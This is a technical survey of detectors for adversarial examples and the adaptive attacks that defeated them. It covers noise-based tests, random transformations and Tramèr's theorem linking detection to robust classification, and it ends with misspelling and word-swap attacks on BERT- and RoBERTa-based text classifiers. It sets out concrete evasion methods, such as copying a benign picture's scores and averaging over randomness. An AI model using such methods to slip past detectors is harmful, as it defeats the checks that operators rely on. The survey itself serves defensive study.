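In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) found that adding noise to adversarial examples raised the probability of the true class, but on average never above that of the wrong class. They therefore used noise only to test how the class scores change, since the scores may move towards the true class even if the label stays wrong.

Write z_k(x) for the classifier's raw score for class k, and let y be the label it gives to x. The gap d_k(x) = z_k(x) − z_y(x) is negative for every other class k. The test adds random noise η many times and measures the average shift in the gap,

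g_k(x) = E[ d_k(x + η) ] − d_k(x).

Noise blurs the difference between cats and dogs more than the difference between cats and lorries, so the same shift can be normal for one pair of classes and suspicious for another. The test therefore standardises it,

ḡ_k(x) = (g_k(x) − μ_{y,k}) / σ_{y,k},

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the shift on benign pictures of class y. It flags x if ḡ_k(x) reaches the threshold τ_{y,k} for any k. With ten classes there are 90 such thresholds.

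Suppose a classifier gives a picture a score of 10 for "dog" and 8 for "cat", and noise changes these to 8.5 and 8 on average. The cat score minus the dog score rises from −2 to −0.5, a shift of 1.5. If the shift on benign dog pictures has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standardised shift is 3. A threshold of 2 would flag the picture, although the classifier still labels it "dog". The test would also give "cat" as the likely true label, because it selects the class that exceeds its threshold by the most.

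Roth and colleagues attributed the shift to the shape of the region that an adversarial example occupies. They described it as a narrow cone surrounded by the true class, so that random steps tend to lead back to that class. The adversarial examples were on average farther from the nearest decision boundary than the original pictures (0.37 compared with 0.27), so the shift does not simply reflect closeness to a boundary.

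Against PGD at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the test detected 99.1% of adversarial examples for the best classifier, with 0.2% false positives. For two smaller networks it detected 95.0% and 93.8%, with 0.8% and 1.4% false positives. On five ImageNet classifiers it detected at least 99.6% at ε = 2/255, with at most 1.9% false positives.

Roth and colleagues also tested the detector against an attacker who knew about the noise and averaged every PGD step over 100 noisy copies of the image. Detection on CIFAR-10 fell to between 71.4% and 81.3%, with 2.8% to 4.5% false positives. They concluded that an informed attacker could not evade the detector. This overstates the result, since the detector missed more than a quarter of the attacks on their best classifier.

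### Copying the scores of a benign picture

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, explained why averaging over noise had not been enough. They split the shift into two parts:

g_k(x) = E[ z_k(x + η) − z_y(x + η) ] + [ z_y(x) − z_k(x) ].

The first part is large if class k scores high under noise. The second is large if the classifier was very confident in y before the noise. A Carlini-Wagner attack stops near the boundary, so noise easily changes the label and the first part reveals the attack. PGD keeps raising the score of the wrong class, which makes the second part abnormally large. Averaging PGD over noise reduces the first part but not the second.

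An attacker therefore needs an adversarial example with ordinary confidence. Tramèr and colleagues got one by choosing a benign picture x_t from another class and using PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²,

so that the attacked picture copied its scores. The test detected only 17% of these examples. A version that used ten kinds of noise, and needed thousands of noisy copies to classify one picture, detected even fewer, at 10%. Checking more kinds of noise gives benign pictures more chances to fail, so each threshold has to be looser. When the attack also averaged over the noise, it fooled the classifier every time and the detection rate fell to zero. It used the same ε = 8/255 at which Roth and colleagues had reported 71.4%.

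*Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) had independently described a very similar attack. It makes the adversarial picture's scores match the average scores of benign pictures in the target class, both with and without noise. The table gives the noise test's detection rates on CIFAR-10 at 5% false positives, with pixel values from −1 to 1.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Carlini-Wagner loss | Same, averaged over noise | Copied scores |
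|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

The middle column resembles Roth and colleagues' own adaptive attack and would leave the same impression, that the detector weakens but still works.

Hosseini and colleagues then tried to fix the test by replacing the thresholds with a small neural network that took the scores with and without noise as input. It caught at most 1.6% of the examples with copied scores. Training it on such examples raised detection to 62.7%, but this fell to 1.7% when they attacked the new detector directly. After many rounds of alternating attack and training, the detection rate was 2.9%. All these rates are for 5% false positives. Flagging pictures at random would catch 5% of adversarial examples, so every result except the 62.7% was worse than chance.

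Hosseini and colleagues concluded that class scores cannot separate benign from adversarial inputs. That conclusion is somewhat broader than an experiment with one dataset and one classifier can support, but the experiment clearly refuted the test's assumption that adversarial examples are sensitive to noise. Particular attacks produce examples with that sensitivity, but other adversarial examples can lack it even when the classifier is accurate.

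Tramèr and colleagues did not settle whether the noise test would work on a classifier that had undergone adversarial training, which makes it hard to copy the scores of another class. In 2020, *Beware the Black-Box* found no case of anyone trying the test against attackers who could only query the model.

### Requiring an input to be stable and easy to attack

An attacker can make an adversarial picture withstand random noise by moving it deeper into the region of the wrong class. Yu, Hu and colleagues pointed out in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) that a gradient attack then needs unusually many steps to change the picture's label. With an ordinary picture, random noise hardly affects the classifier's output, yet a gradient attack can change the label in a few steps. This is possible because a picture has so many dimensions that a random step is very unlikely to follow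 one of the directions that lead quickly to a boundary.

Their detector accepts a picture only if it has both properties:

‖f(x) − f(x + η)‖₁ ≤ τ₁ and K(x) ≤ τ₂,

where K(x) is the number of attack steps needed to change the label. The detector counts the steps to a chosen class and to any other class separately, with a threshold for each. The second requirement may look backwards, since it rejects a picture for being too hard to attack. But a picture just past the boundary should fail the noise requirement, and one far past it should fail the step count. An earlier defence from 2017 had relied on noise alone, and an attack that produced high-confidence examples had broken it by 2018. The step count would have stopped that attack.

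Against static attacks on ImageNet with a limit of 0.03 per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1, the detector caught 97.6% of PGD and 98.1% of Carlini-Wagner examples at 5% false positives. Yu and colleagues then built an adaptive attack with a limit of 0.1, which often left visible distortion. Its worst results against this attack were 49.0% caught at 20% false positives and 26.4% at 10%. Flagging pictures at random would catch 20% and 10%, so these results are better than chance but not strong. Feature squeezing caught at most 0.3% under a comparable attack. The detector was also slow, taking about five seconds for an ordinary picture.

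An attacker seemed able to satisfy either requirement only by failing the other. When PGD used small optimisation steps, the noise requirement alone caught 58.5% of its adversarial examples and the targeted step count caught 20.5%. With steps ten times larger, the figures were 6.6% and 72.4%. Yu and colleagues called the two requirements mutually exclusive for an attacker, although natural pictures satisfy both.

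Tramèr and colleagues instead suspected that the attack was at fault. It minimised the sum of four terms: one for the wrong label, one for the noise and two for the step counts. Only the first had an adjustable weight, and the step-count terms needed approximate gradients. A search like this can easily get stuck even if a solution exists.

They also found a fault in the code. Standard PGD under an L∞ limit uses only the sign of the gradient, so every step has the same size. Yu and colleagues' version used the gradient itself, so its steps shrank when the gradient did. The gradient can be 10⁻⁵ or less when the classifier is confident and close to 1 when it is uncertain. The detector counted steps using the same code, so its count was a poor measure of distance to the boundary.

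The new attack did not combine the requirements into one objective at all. It first ran 100 ordinary PGD steps to get a confident adversarial example x′, then searched along the straight line back to the original picture,

x_α = αx′ + (1 − α)x.

The search moved towards the boundary if a point on the line was stable under noise but too hard to attack, and away from it if the point was easy to attack but unstable. If the point failed both requirements, the attack started again from a new x′. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the examples. It kept to the perturbation limit that Yu and colleagues had chosen, which showed that pictures with a wrong label and both natural properties existed near the originals.

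Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, including the noise test and the two-requirement test. Nearly all the original papers had included an adaptive attack, but better attacks reduced the robustness of every defence. The developers of twelve of the defences confirmed the results.

Not all of the detectors fell to zero robust accuracy. One used a separate adversarially trained network for each class to check the classifier's answer. At 5% false positives, its robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. A version that used those networks as the classifier fell from 55% to 37%. Tramèr and colleagues thought stronger attacks were unlikely to lower these figures much further, because the design was simple and adding attack steps made little difference. But 37% is still below what ordinary adversarial training achieves. *Laundering AI Authority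 with Adversarial Examples* (2026) likewise describes adversarial training as the approach that keeps withstanding adaptive attacks, though it lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

### Random sequences of transformations

A defender can also try to make the transformation unpredictable. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) argued that their best image filters were hard to circumvent because they were random and had no usable gradient. Adaptive attacks later defeated these filters, but people continued to make a stronger version of the argument, that an attacker might prepare for a handful of transformations but surely not for millions.

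Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which Raff and colleagues introduced in 2019, took this furthest. It draws several transformations from a large collection, gives each a random strength and applies them in a random order. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts the possible sequences as

n! / (n − k)!

for k transformations out of n. Choosing five out of ten already gives 30,240 sequences, before counting the different strengths. Raff and colleagues reported 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training. BaRT purifies pictures instead of flagging them, but a detector that draws its transformation at random depends on the same argument.

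The number of possible sequences is a poor measure of how hard the attack is. An attacker who uses expectation over transformation may need only a modest random sample of them at each step. ME-Net, another of the thirteen defences, drops a random selection of pixels and reconstructs the picture. The number of possible selections is astronomically large. Its accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures was 35% when the attack used one random selection per step, but 15% when Tramèr and colleagues averaged each step over 40 selections.

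Randomness can help the attacker. One of the thirteen defences mislabelled an unaltered picture 5% to 10% of the time by chance, so anyone could submit the same picture until the defence mislabelled it. Repeated attempts would also work against a random detector. If it catches an adversarial example 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting past it at least once, though the failed attempts would raise alarms.

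Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) examined BaRT in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. Raff and colleagues could not release their code, so Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Raff and colleagues had trained a small network to imitate each transformation that lacked a usable gradient, and used that network's gradient instead. Sitawarin and colleagues compared this with other ways of getting a gradient, always at ε = 16/255 and averaging over the randomness. The table gives accuracy on attacked pictures.

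| Source of the attacker's gradient | Nearly all BaRT transformations | Only those with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Trained imitations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Treating each transformation as if it did nothing | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradients where they exist, imitations elsewhere | 25.2% | 26.1% |

Attacking through the imitations worked less well than ignoring the transformations. One reason is that each output pixel of an imitation could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, whereas cropping a picture of 224 by 224 pixels can move its content much further. The imitations had also learned from untouched pictures, but in the attack they received pictures that earlier transformations had changed. A single bad imitation could make the gradient wrong for the whole sequence. BaRT had looked strong largely because the attack on it followed misleading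 gradients.

Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence of this kind they could. They collected 33 transformations, all with usable gradients, and ran an automated search for the transformation strengths and probabilities that gave the highest accuracy under attack. The defence averages the classifier's outputs over many randomly transformed copies of the input. On Imagenette, it classified 89.0% of clean pictures correctly, and 70.8% under the standard attack that averages over transformations. A new attack with a better loss function and optimiser reduced this to 6.3%. On CIFAR-10, the standard attack cut accuracy from 81.1% to 33.8%, and the new attack cut it to 29.9%.

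Averaging over the randomness is necessary for a fair test but may not be enough. If the gradient varies a lot from one draw to the next, a poor optimiser makes slow progress and the defence looks robust. Even with averaging, AutoAttack, a standard package of strong attacks, left accuracy on Imagenette at 85.5%, so a defender who relied on it would have concluded that the defence barely needed improving.

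Opinions on BaRT still differed after this. A few months later, *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) counted it among the few defences that had held up against attacks designed for them. That paper used the original implementation. The rebuilt version may differ from it in ways that matter, and was tested on ten classes rather than a thousand. But correcting an identifiable mistake in the attack cut the rebuilt version's accuracy from 52% to 25%, and it is hard to see why that mistake would matter less on the original.

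Sitawarin and colleagues also used their attack to adversarially train the random defence. This made the defence much more robust, but on CIFAR-10 it still did worse than adversarial training without random transformations.

### Recovering the label by attacking the input again

Yu and colleagues' step count flags inputs that are hard to attack, while Attack as Defense, a detector from 2021, flags inputs that are easy to attack. Like Wang and colleagues' mutation test, Attack as Defense relies on most attacks stopping just past the boundary, where a second attack needs very few steps to change the label again. Both rules can work on static attacks because an adversarial example's distance from the boundary depends on the attack that made it. Roth and colleagues' PGD examples were farther from the boundary than the original pictures were, while Carlini-Wagner examples are usually very close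 to it. An adaptive attacker can choose a distance in between.

Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, used a second attack to recover the original label. Their method, published in January 2026, starts once some other detector has flagged the input. It follows the gradient that lowers the classifier's confidence in the current label, continues until the label changes, and takes the new label as the answer. If an attacker has found the smallest perturbation δ that works, then

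C(x + (1 − μ)δ) = C(x)

for some very small μ, so a tiny step back towards x restores the correct label. The defender does not know x or δ. Near a boundary between two classes, though, the direction that most reduces confidence in the wrong one should point roughly back towards the right one.

They tested this on 1,000 successful adversarial examples for each of seven untargeted attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The second attack recovered the original label for 91% to 100% of them, whichever of three methods they used. It needed only very small perturbations. On CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner perturbations had an average L2 size of 0.157, and the second attack undid the label change with less than 0.003. On a set of ten spoken commands, it recovered the original label at least 97.9% of the time.

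The second attack can recover the original label without reversing the first. LocalSearch, a black-box attack that makes large changes to a few pixels, produced perturbations almost at right angles to the correction, and the method still recovered at least 91% of the labels. A majority vote over 25 noisy copies recovered at most 42% on LocalSearch, but it did surprisingly well on some other attacks, including 97.3% for DeepFool on ImageNet. If the boundary were flat, noise should move an image back across it only about half the time. Morimoto and colleagues inferred that the original class surrounds these examples, which agrees with the cone that Roth and colleagues had described.

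Labels were harder to recover after targeted attacks. The method recovered at least 91% of labels on all three datasets when FGSM aimed at the model's second most likely class, but only about 17% on MNIST, 12% on CIFAR-10 and 14% to 16% on ImageNet when it aimed at the fifth most likely. These examples lay farther from the original class, sometimes with a third class in between, and the second attack could end up in that class instead. Recovery was higher for Carlini-Wagner examples aimed at the fifth most likely class, at 81% to 95%.

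The method assumes that every input is adversarial, so it gives a wrong label to any correctly classified benign picture that the detector flags by mistake. Morimoto and colleagues combined it with Attack as Defense on ImageNet, where one version gave the right label to 98.2% of attacked pictures but only 87.6% of benign ones. If one input in 10,000 were adversarial, that would mean about 1,240 new errors on benign pictures for every attack. A system that withheld its answer for flagged inputs would not replace correct labels with wrong ones.

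All the attacks in these experiments, including the black-box ones, were aimed only at the classifier, not at the recovery step or the detector. They came from a standard software library with default settings. An attacker who knew about the method could push the picture deeper into the wrong class, or place it next to a third class so that the second attack produces another wrong label. The FGSM results suggest that this need not be difficult, since FGSM defeated the recovery step most of the time even though it was not designed to.

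## Why a reliable detector would also give a robust classifier (2021 to 2026)

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone who has a detector that is reliable against perturbations of size ε can build a classifier that is just as reliable against perturbations of size ε/2. Detection is therefore closer in difficulty to robust classification than it looked to the many researchers who took it up because it seemed easier. The resulting classifier may be far too slow to use, but the theorem makes it possible to judge a detector's claims without attacking it.

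### The theorem and its proof

Treat a classifier and its detector as one system F, which outputs either a label or ⊥, meaning that it rejects the input. F is robust at distance ε on a clean input x with correct label y if

- F(x) = y, and
- F(x̂) is either y or ⊥ for every x̂ within ε of x.

The first condition excludes systems that are safe only because they reject everything.

We can use F to build a classifier G that always gives an answer. G runs F on the input x̂ and returns F's label if F accepts. If F rejects, G searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that F accepts, and returns F's label for that input. If there is none, G guesses.

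Suppose F is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker has moved x to some x̂ at most ε/2 away. The search must succeed, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and F accepts x. Let x′ be the accepted input that G ends up using, which may be x̂ itself. By the triangle inequality,

Δ(x, x′) ≤ Δ(x, x̂) + Δ(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

F did not reject x′, and x′ is within ε of x, so F(x′) = y and G returns the right label. G is therefore robust at ε/2 on every clean input where F is robust at ε.

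Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The converse also holds. Given a classifier C that is robust at ε/2, the detector rejects x̂ whenever C gives a different label to some input within ε/2 of it. If the detector accepts an x̂ within ε of an input x with label y, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. C gives that point the same label as x̂, because the detector accepted x̂, and the label y, because C is robust around x. So C also gives x̂ the label y. The detector loses some clean accuracy because it rejects clean inputs that C classifies correctly but not robustly.

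### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem ignores computing time. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and nobody can search every point within ε/2 of it when F is a deep network. A fast, reliable detector could therefore exist even if every robust classifier were slow. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training pictures, which suggests that the limiting factor is data, and G needs no more data than F did. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on experience with current methods and is not part of the proof.

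We also cannot use the theorem to judge detectors against weak attackers, because its premise covers every input within ε, including those that no known attack would find. A detector that does not meet this premise might still be useful against people who run published attacks unchanged.

Finally, the proof requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. Adversarial patches are usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels they cover, and this measure does not satisfy it.

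### Models that output a number

Tramèr states the theorem for labels, but the proof works equally well for a model that outputs a number. "The right label" becomes "an error of at most δ". Let y be the true value, and call F robust on x at distance ε if it accepts x with |F(x) − y| ≤ δ and, for every x̂ within ε of x, either rejects x̂ or has |F(x̂) − y| ≤ δ. Build G as before. For any x̂ within ε/2 of x, the search finds an accepted x′ within ε of x, so

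|G(x̂) − y| = |F(x′) − y| ≤ δ.

Only the distance between inputs has to obey the triangle inequality, so the output can be a series of future values, and any measure of forecast error can replace the absolute difference.

Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's temperature from past readings. Its detector guarantees that if an attacker changes each reading by at most 2 degrees, every forecast it accepts is within 1.5 degrees of the true temperature. Then a forecaster exists that never rejects an input and stays within 1.5 degrees of the true temperature when an attacker changes each reading by at most 1 degree, though it may be very slow.

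A guarantee is informative only when δ is smaller than the error an attacker could cause without the detector. If changes of 2 degrees could never push the model's error above 1.5 degrees, a detector that accepts every input would meet the definition.

The converse gives a weaker guarantee when the model predicts numbers. Suppose a forecaster's error is at most δ for all inputs within ε/2 of x. Its forecasts for those inputs can still differ by up to 2δ, so a detector has to tolerate differences of that size to avoid rejecting x. The forecast for an accepted input x̂ at distance ε from x can then differ by 2δ from the forecast at the halfway point, which can itself be off by δ. The error of an accepted forecast is therefore guaranteed to be at most 3δ instead of δ.

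### Checking what published detectors claimed

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Most of the papers had not reported robust accuracy with detection, meaning the share of inputs on which the whole system is robust, so Tramèr estimated it from

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + miss rate + error rate on clean inputs).

For example, one detector from 2021 missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L2 limit of 4, and its false positive rate was at most 20%. Its classifier got 5% of clean pictures wrong. These figures imply that the detector and classifier together have a robust accuracy of at least 56%, and so that a classifier alone could reach 56% at a limit of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

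For 12 of the 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier more robust than any that existed. The table shows four whose designs appeared in earlier sections.

| Detector | Dataset and limit ε | Implied robust accuracy at ε/2 | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
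| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet, L2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, L∞, 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

The word "claim" slightly overstates what some of these papers said. Tramèr treated detection rates against fixed attacks as estimates of the worst case, but Xu and colleagues had not described theirs that way. Still, readers often interpreted such rates as worst-case estimates, and the comparison shows how inaccurate that interpretation was.

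Passing the check is only weak evidence that a detector works. The noise test of Roth and colleagues was one of the two detectors that passed, even though adaptive attackers had already reduced its detection rate to zero. The check only catches implausibly strong claims, so a false claim can pass if it is modest.

Certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of robustness, allow a more reliable comparison because weak attacks can't inflate their figures. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When both limits were doubled, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255. In both comparisons, the option to reject inputs doubled the perturbation that the defence could handle but did not raise robust accuracy.

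### How robust classifiers are now

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with AutoAttack and also records any stronger attack that someone finds. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the best classifier gets 93.68% of clean pictures right and 73.71% of attacked ones, compared with about 47% of attacked ones for adversarial training in 2018. The best classifier also trained on 300 million synthetic pictures, which fits Tramèr's view that data is the bottleneck. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%.

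The runner-up on CIFAR-10 is the leading network with an added step that removes small variations in its internal features. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, which would have made it the leader. An attack that approximated the gradient of the added step, using the method of Athalye and colleagues, lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the network without the step. The same step failed in the same way on CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25%.

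If the leaderboard's figure for the leading CIFAR-10 classifier is right, the converse theorem implies that a detector exists with a robust accuracy of about 74% at 16/255. Anyone who reports a much better detector at that limit is also claiming a record in robust classification.

### Comparing a picture with fifty altered copies

*Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) combined a transformation test with a second model. Its detector, BEYOND, makes 50 altered copies of a picture, for example by rotating it or changing its colours. The second model was trained without labels, through self-supervised learning, to give altered versions of the same picture similar internal representations.

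BEYOND counts the copies that the second model labels the same way the classifier labeled the original. It also counts the copies whose representations are close to the original's, measured by the angle between the two vectors. It flags the picture if either count falls below its threshold. It sets both thresholds using only clean pictures.

At a 5% false positive rate, BEYOND detected 83% to 93% of adversarial examples from static attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack. On ImageNet, it detected 61% to 90%.

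The adaptive tests used Orthogonal-PGD, an attack designed to fool a classifier and a detector together. Here robust accuracy means the share of attacked pictures that the system either flags or labels correctly, again at 5% false positives:

| Defence | ε = 0.01 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| BEYOND with an ordinary classifier | 88.38% | 13.80% |
| BEYOND with an adversarially trained classifier | 96.30% | 94.50% |

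Four earlier detectors all scored 0% at 8/255, so 13.80% was an improvement, but most attacks at that limit still got through.

The 94.50% is higher than the leading RobustBench classifier's accuracy on clean pictures, but it leaves out false positives and most errors on clean inputs, which Tramèr's check has to count. The adversarially trained classifiers that He, Yang and colleagues used elsewhere in the paper got 8% to 12% of clean pictures wrong. Subtracting those errors, the 5% false positives and the 5.5% of attacks that succeeded from 100% leaves a robust accuracy of at least 78% to 82%. By Tramèr's theorem, that implies a classifier with the same robust accuracy at 4/255, where the best one in 2021 had 79%. This would be a very good result, but the theorem gives no strong reason to reject it.

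The attack gives more cause for doubt. With an ordinary classifier, which has almost no robustness, BEYOND stopped about 14% of attacks at 8/255. The adversarially trained classifiers withstood 62% to 66% of AutoAttack examples without BEYOND. To raise that to 94.50%, BEYOND would have to stop roughly 85% of the rest. Perhaps fooling a robust classifier uses up so much of the permitted perturbation that little is left for evading the detector, or perhaps the attack got stuck before finding inputs that fool both.

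He, Yang and colleagues argue that an attacker can't easily pass both of BEYOND's tests, because the label test requires a large perturbation and the representation test a small one. They measured the gradients for the two goals and found that they conflicted on about half of the pixels (49% to 56% in one set of measurements). But two unrelated gradients would also disagree in sign about half the time, so this is poor evidence that the goals oppose each other. Yu and colleagues had made a similar argument about their two requirements, and it failed when someone stopped optimising both at once.

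### Scores from a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To do this, it learns the score, ∇ₓ log p(x), which points in the direction that increases a picture's probability fastest. Natural pictures tend to have scores of smaller magnitude than adversarial ones, but the ranges overlap heavily and depend on how much noise the picture contains.

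Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, therefore averaged over noise levels. Their detector, EPS-AD, adds noise of many strengths t to the picture and computes

S(x) = E over t of [ ∇ₓ log pₜ(x) ],

where pₜ is the distribution of pictures after noise of strength t. It then compares S(x) with the same quantity for a set of natural pictures. The similarity between two of these vectors is

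k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²),

and a picture whose vector has little average similarity to the natural ones is suspicious. Comparing whole vectors keeps information about direction that their lengths alone would lose.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the method works if natural pictures follow a simple Gaussian distribution. In that case, a perturbation shifts the average of S(x) in proportion to its size, so smaller perturbations are harder to detect. Real pictures are not Gaussian, so the main evidence is experimental. EPS-AD outperformed earlier detectors against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

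EPS-AD doesn't use the classifier's output, so it is independent of the classifier, but an attacker can still include the diffusion model when searching for an adversarial input. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes EPS-AD as vulnerable to adaptive attacks that do this. Feng Liu worked on both methods.

USAD, by Zhou and colleagues, tests batches of queries instead of single pictures. It compares the classifier's internal features for a batch with those for a set of clean pictures. One statistic measures whether the features are more or less spread out than usual, and another measures how they vary when the detector adds Gaussian noise. To set the threshold, USAD pools the batch with the clean pictures, reshuffles them many times and records how large the difference becomes by chance. Setting the threshold this way limits the rate of false alarms on clean batches.

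USAD detected almost every attack at 4/255 with batches of only ten queries, and Zhou and colleagues report that it also withstood an adaptive attack. In their tests, though, at least 20% of the queries in an attacked batch were adversarial. An attacker who sends one altered picture among thousands of ordinary ones stays far below that share. USAD's alarm also applies to the whole batch, and a harmless change in the kind of pictures people submit can set it off. Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply to USAD, because USAD gives no guarantee about any single input.

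### Detectors from 2026

Detectors still commonly check whether a prediction stays consistent under small changes to the input. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), which makes no claim of robustness, tested this check on 14 classifiers against static PGD. The ROC-AUC fell as the adversarial perturbations grew, from 0.83 at ε = 2/255 to 0.80 at 4/255 and 0.73 at 8/255. Flagging low confidence instead gave 0.370, 0.105 and 0.023, because PGD makes the classifier very confident in the wrong label. Flagging unusually high confidence would have scored 0.977 at 8/255, but an attacker could defeat that rule by stopping the attack earlier.

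Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, put consistency in the middle of a three-stage system. The first stage is a network trained to sort pictures into six categories, one clean and five for different kinds of attack. The second makes ten randomly altered copies and computes five numbers from them, including how often the label changes and how stable the internal features are. The third turns those numbers into an amount of evidence eᵢ ≥ 0 for each category and an uncertainty

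u = 6 / (6 + Σ eᵢ),

which is 1 when there is no evidence and falls to 0.1 when the evidence adds up to 54. The system can reject inputs with a high u.

On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the ROC-AUC ranged from 0.883 for attacks that rotate or warp the picture to 0.961 for FGSM, and averaged 0.918. For attacks missing from the training data, such as AutoAttack and DeepFool, it was about 0.84 to 0.86. Removing the altered copies lowered the overall figure by about four points. These are static results, because the attacker had full access to the classifier but never targeted AEGIS itself. Boughdiri and colleagues write that they trained the last two stages only on clean pictures, so it is unclear how the final stage learned to distinguish five kinds of attack.

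Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, tested attackers who knew about the detector. Their method is meant to keep a detector in use after its owner replaces the classifier. GraphRectify takes internal features from four depths of the classifier, compresses each into 128 numbers, and links the four into a graph according to how similar they are. A small network, trained on clean pictures and pictures attacked with PGD, takes this graph as input and outputs the probability of an attack. When the classifier is replaced, GraphRectify keeps the small network and learns small corrections that make the new classifier's features resemble the old one's. The old classifier has to keep running alongside the new one.

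The adaptive attacks were rewarded for looking clean as well as for producing a wrong label. At a perturbation size of 8/255, they reduced the classifiers' average accuracy over three datasets from 85% to 9%. GraphRectify's ROC-AUC was 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. At a fixed threshold, GraphRectify judged 70.8% of pictures correctly.

Oddly, GraphRectify did worst against FGSM, a single-step attack, with a ROC-AUC of 0.836, and best against a 100-step attack, with 0.912. Athalye and colleagues had listed single-step attacks beating iterative ones as a warning sign. Some FGSM images may have looked clean to the detector because they had failed to fool the classifier, but the attacks' settings are another likely cause. Vashagh and Razavi-Far gave the two rewards equal weight in every experiment, so the longer attacks may have kept raising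 the classifier's error when they should have been evading the detector.

The figures are modest even if taken at face value. If half of the test pictures were clean, a detection accuracy of 70.8% means that the false positive rate and the miss rate add up to about 58%. With the classifiers' 15% error on clean pictures, Tramèr's formula then gives a robust accuracy of at least 27%. The best adversarially trained classifier gets 73.71% on CIFAR-10 at the same ε without rejecting anything. The comparison is inexact because the formula is pessimistic and the 70.8% is an average that includes two other datasets.

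## Text classifiers: replacing words and comparing labels (2018 to 2026)

An attack on a text classifier has to replace whole characters or words, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022) point out in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* that this is why FGSM and BIM, which move the input through a continuous space, don't carry over to text. Text attacks instead try replacements and keep the ones that lower the probability of the correct label.

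The limit ε has no obvious equivalent for text either. Attackers cap the share of words they replace, or accept only sentences that a separate language model rates as close in meaning to the original. Both limits are meant to keep the meaning the same for a reader. The defender's transformation must also preserve meaning, which is harder for text than for images because replacing a single word can turn praise into criticism, whereas a light blur rarely changes what a picture shows.

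### Correcting the text first

The simplest attacks introduce typing errors. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) attacked a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model. A single well-chosen character edit per text cut its accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. They then trained a word-recognition network on words with added, dropped and swapped letters and keyboard slips. Placing this network in front of the classifier raised accuracy to 75%. This defense worked better than off-the-shelf spell checkers and adversarial training, which *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes as a common strategy against misspellings.

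A more accurate word recogniser did not always make the classifier more robust. Robustness also depended on how many different outputs an attacker could get from the recogniser by misspelling the same word. Having fewer possible outputs limits the attacker's options, as feature squeezing does.

A spell checker can't help when the attacker replaces one correctly spelled word with another. *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) introduces DISP, a system in which one network marks words that an attacker may have changed and a second estimates the original words from context. DISP handles both misspellings and word swaps, but it has to be trained on adversarial examples.

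### A film review, attacked and restored

*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for detecting word swaps without training a detection network. In one example, their classifier, based on the language model RoBERTa, labelled the film review "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with a probability of 99.9%.

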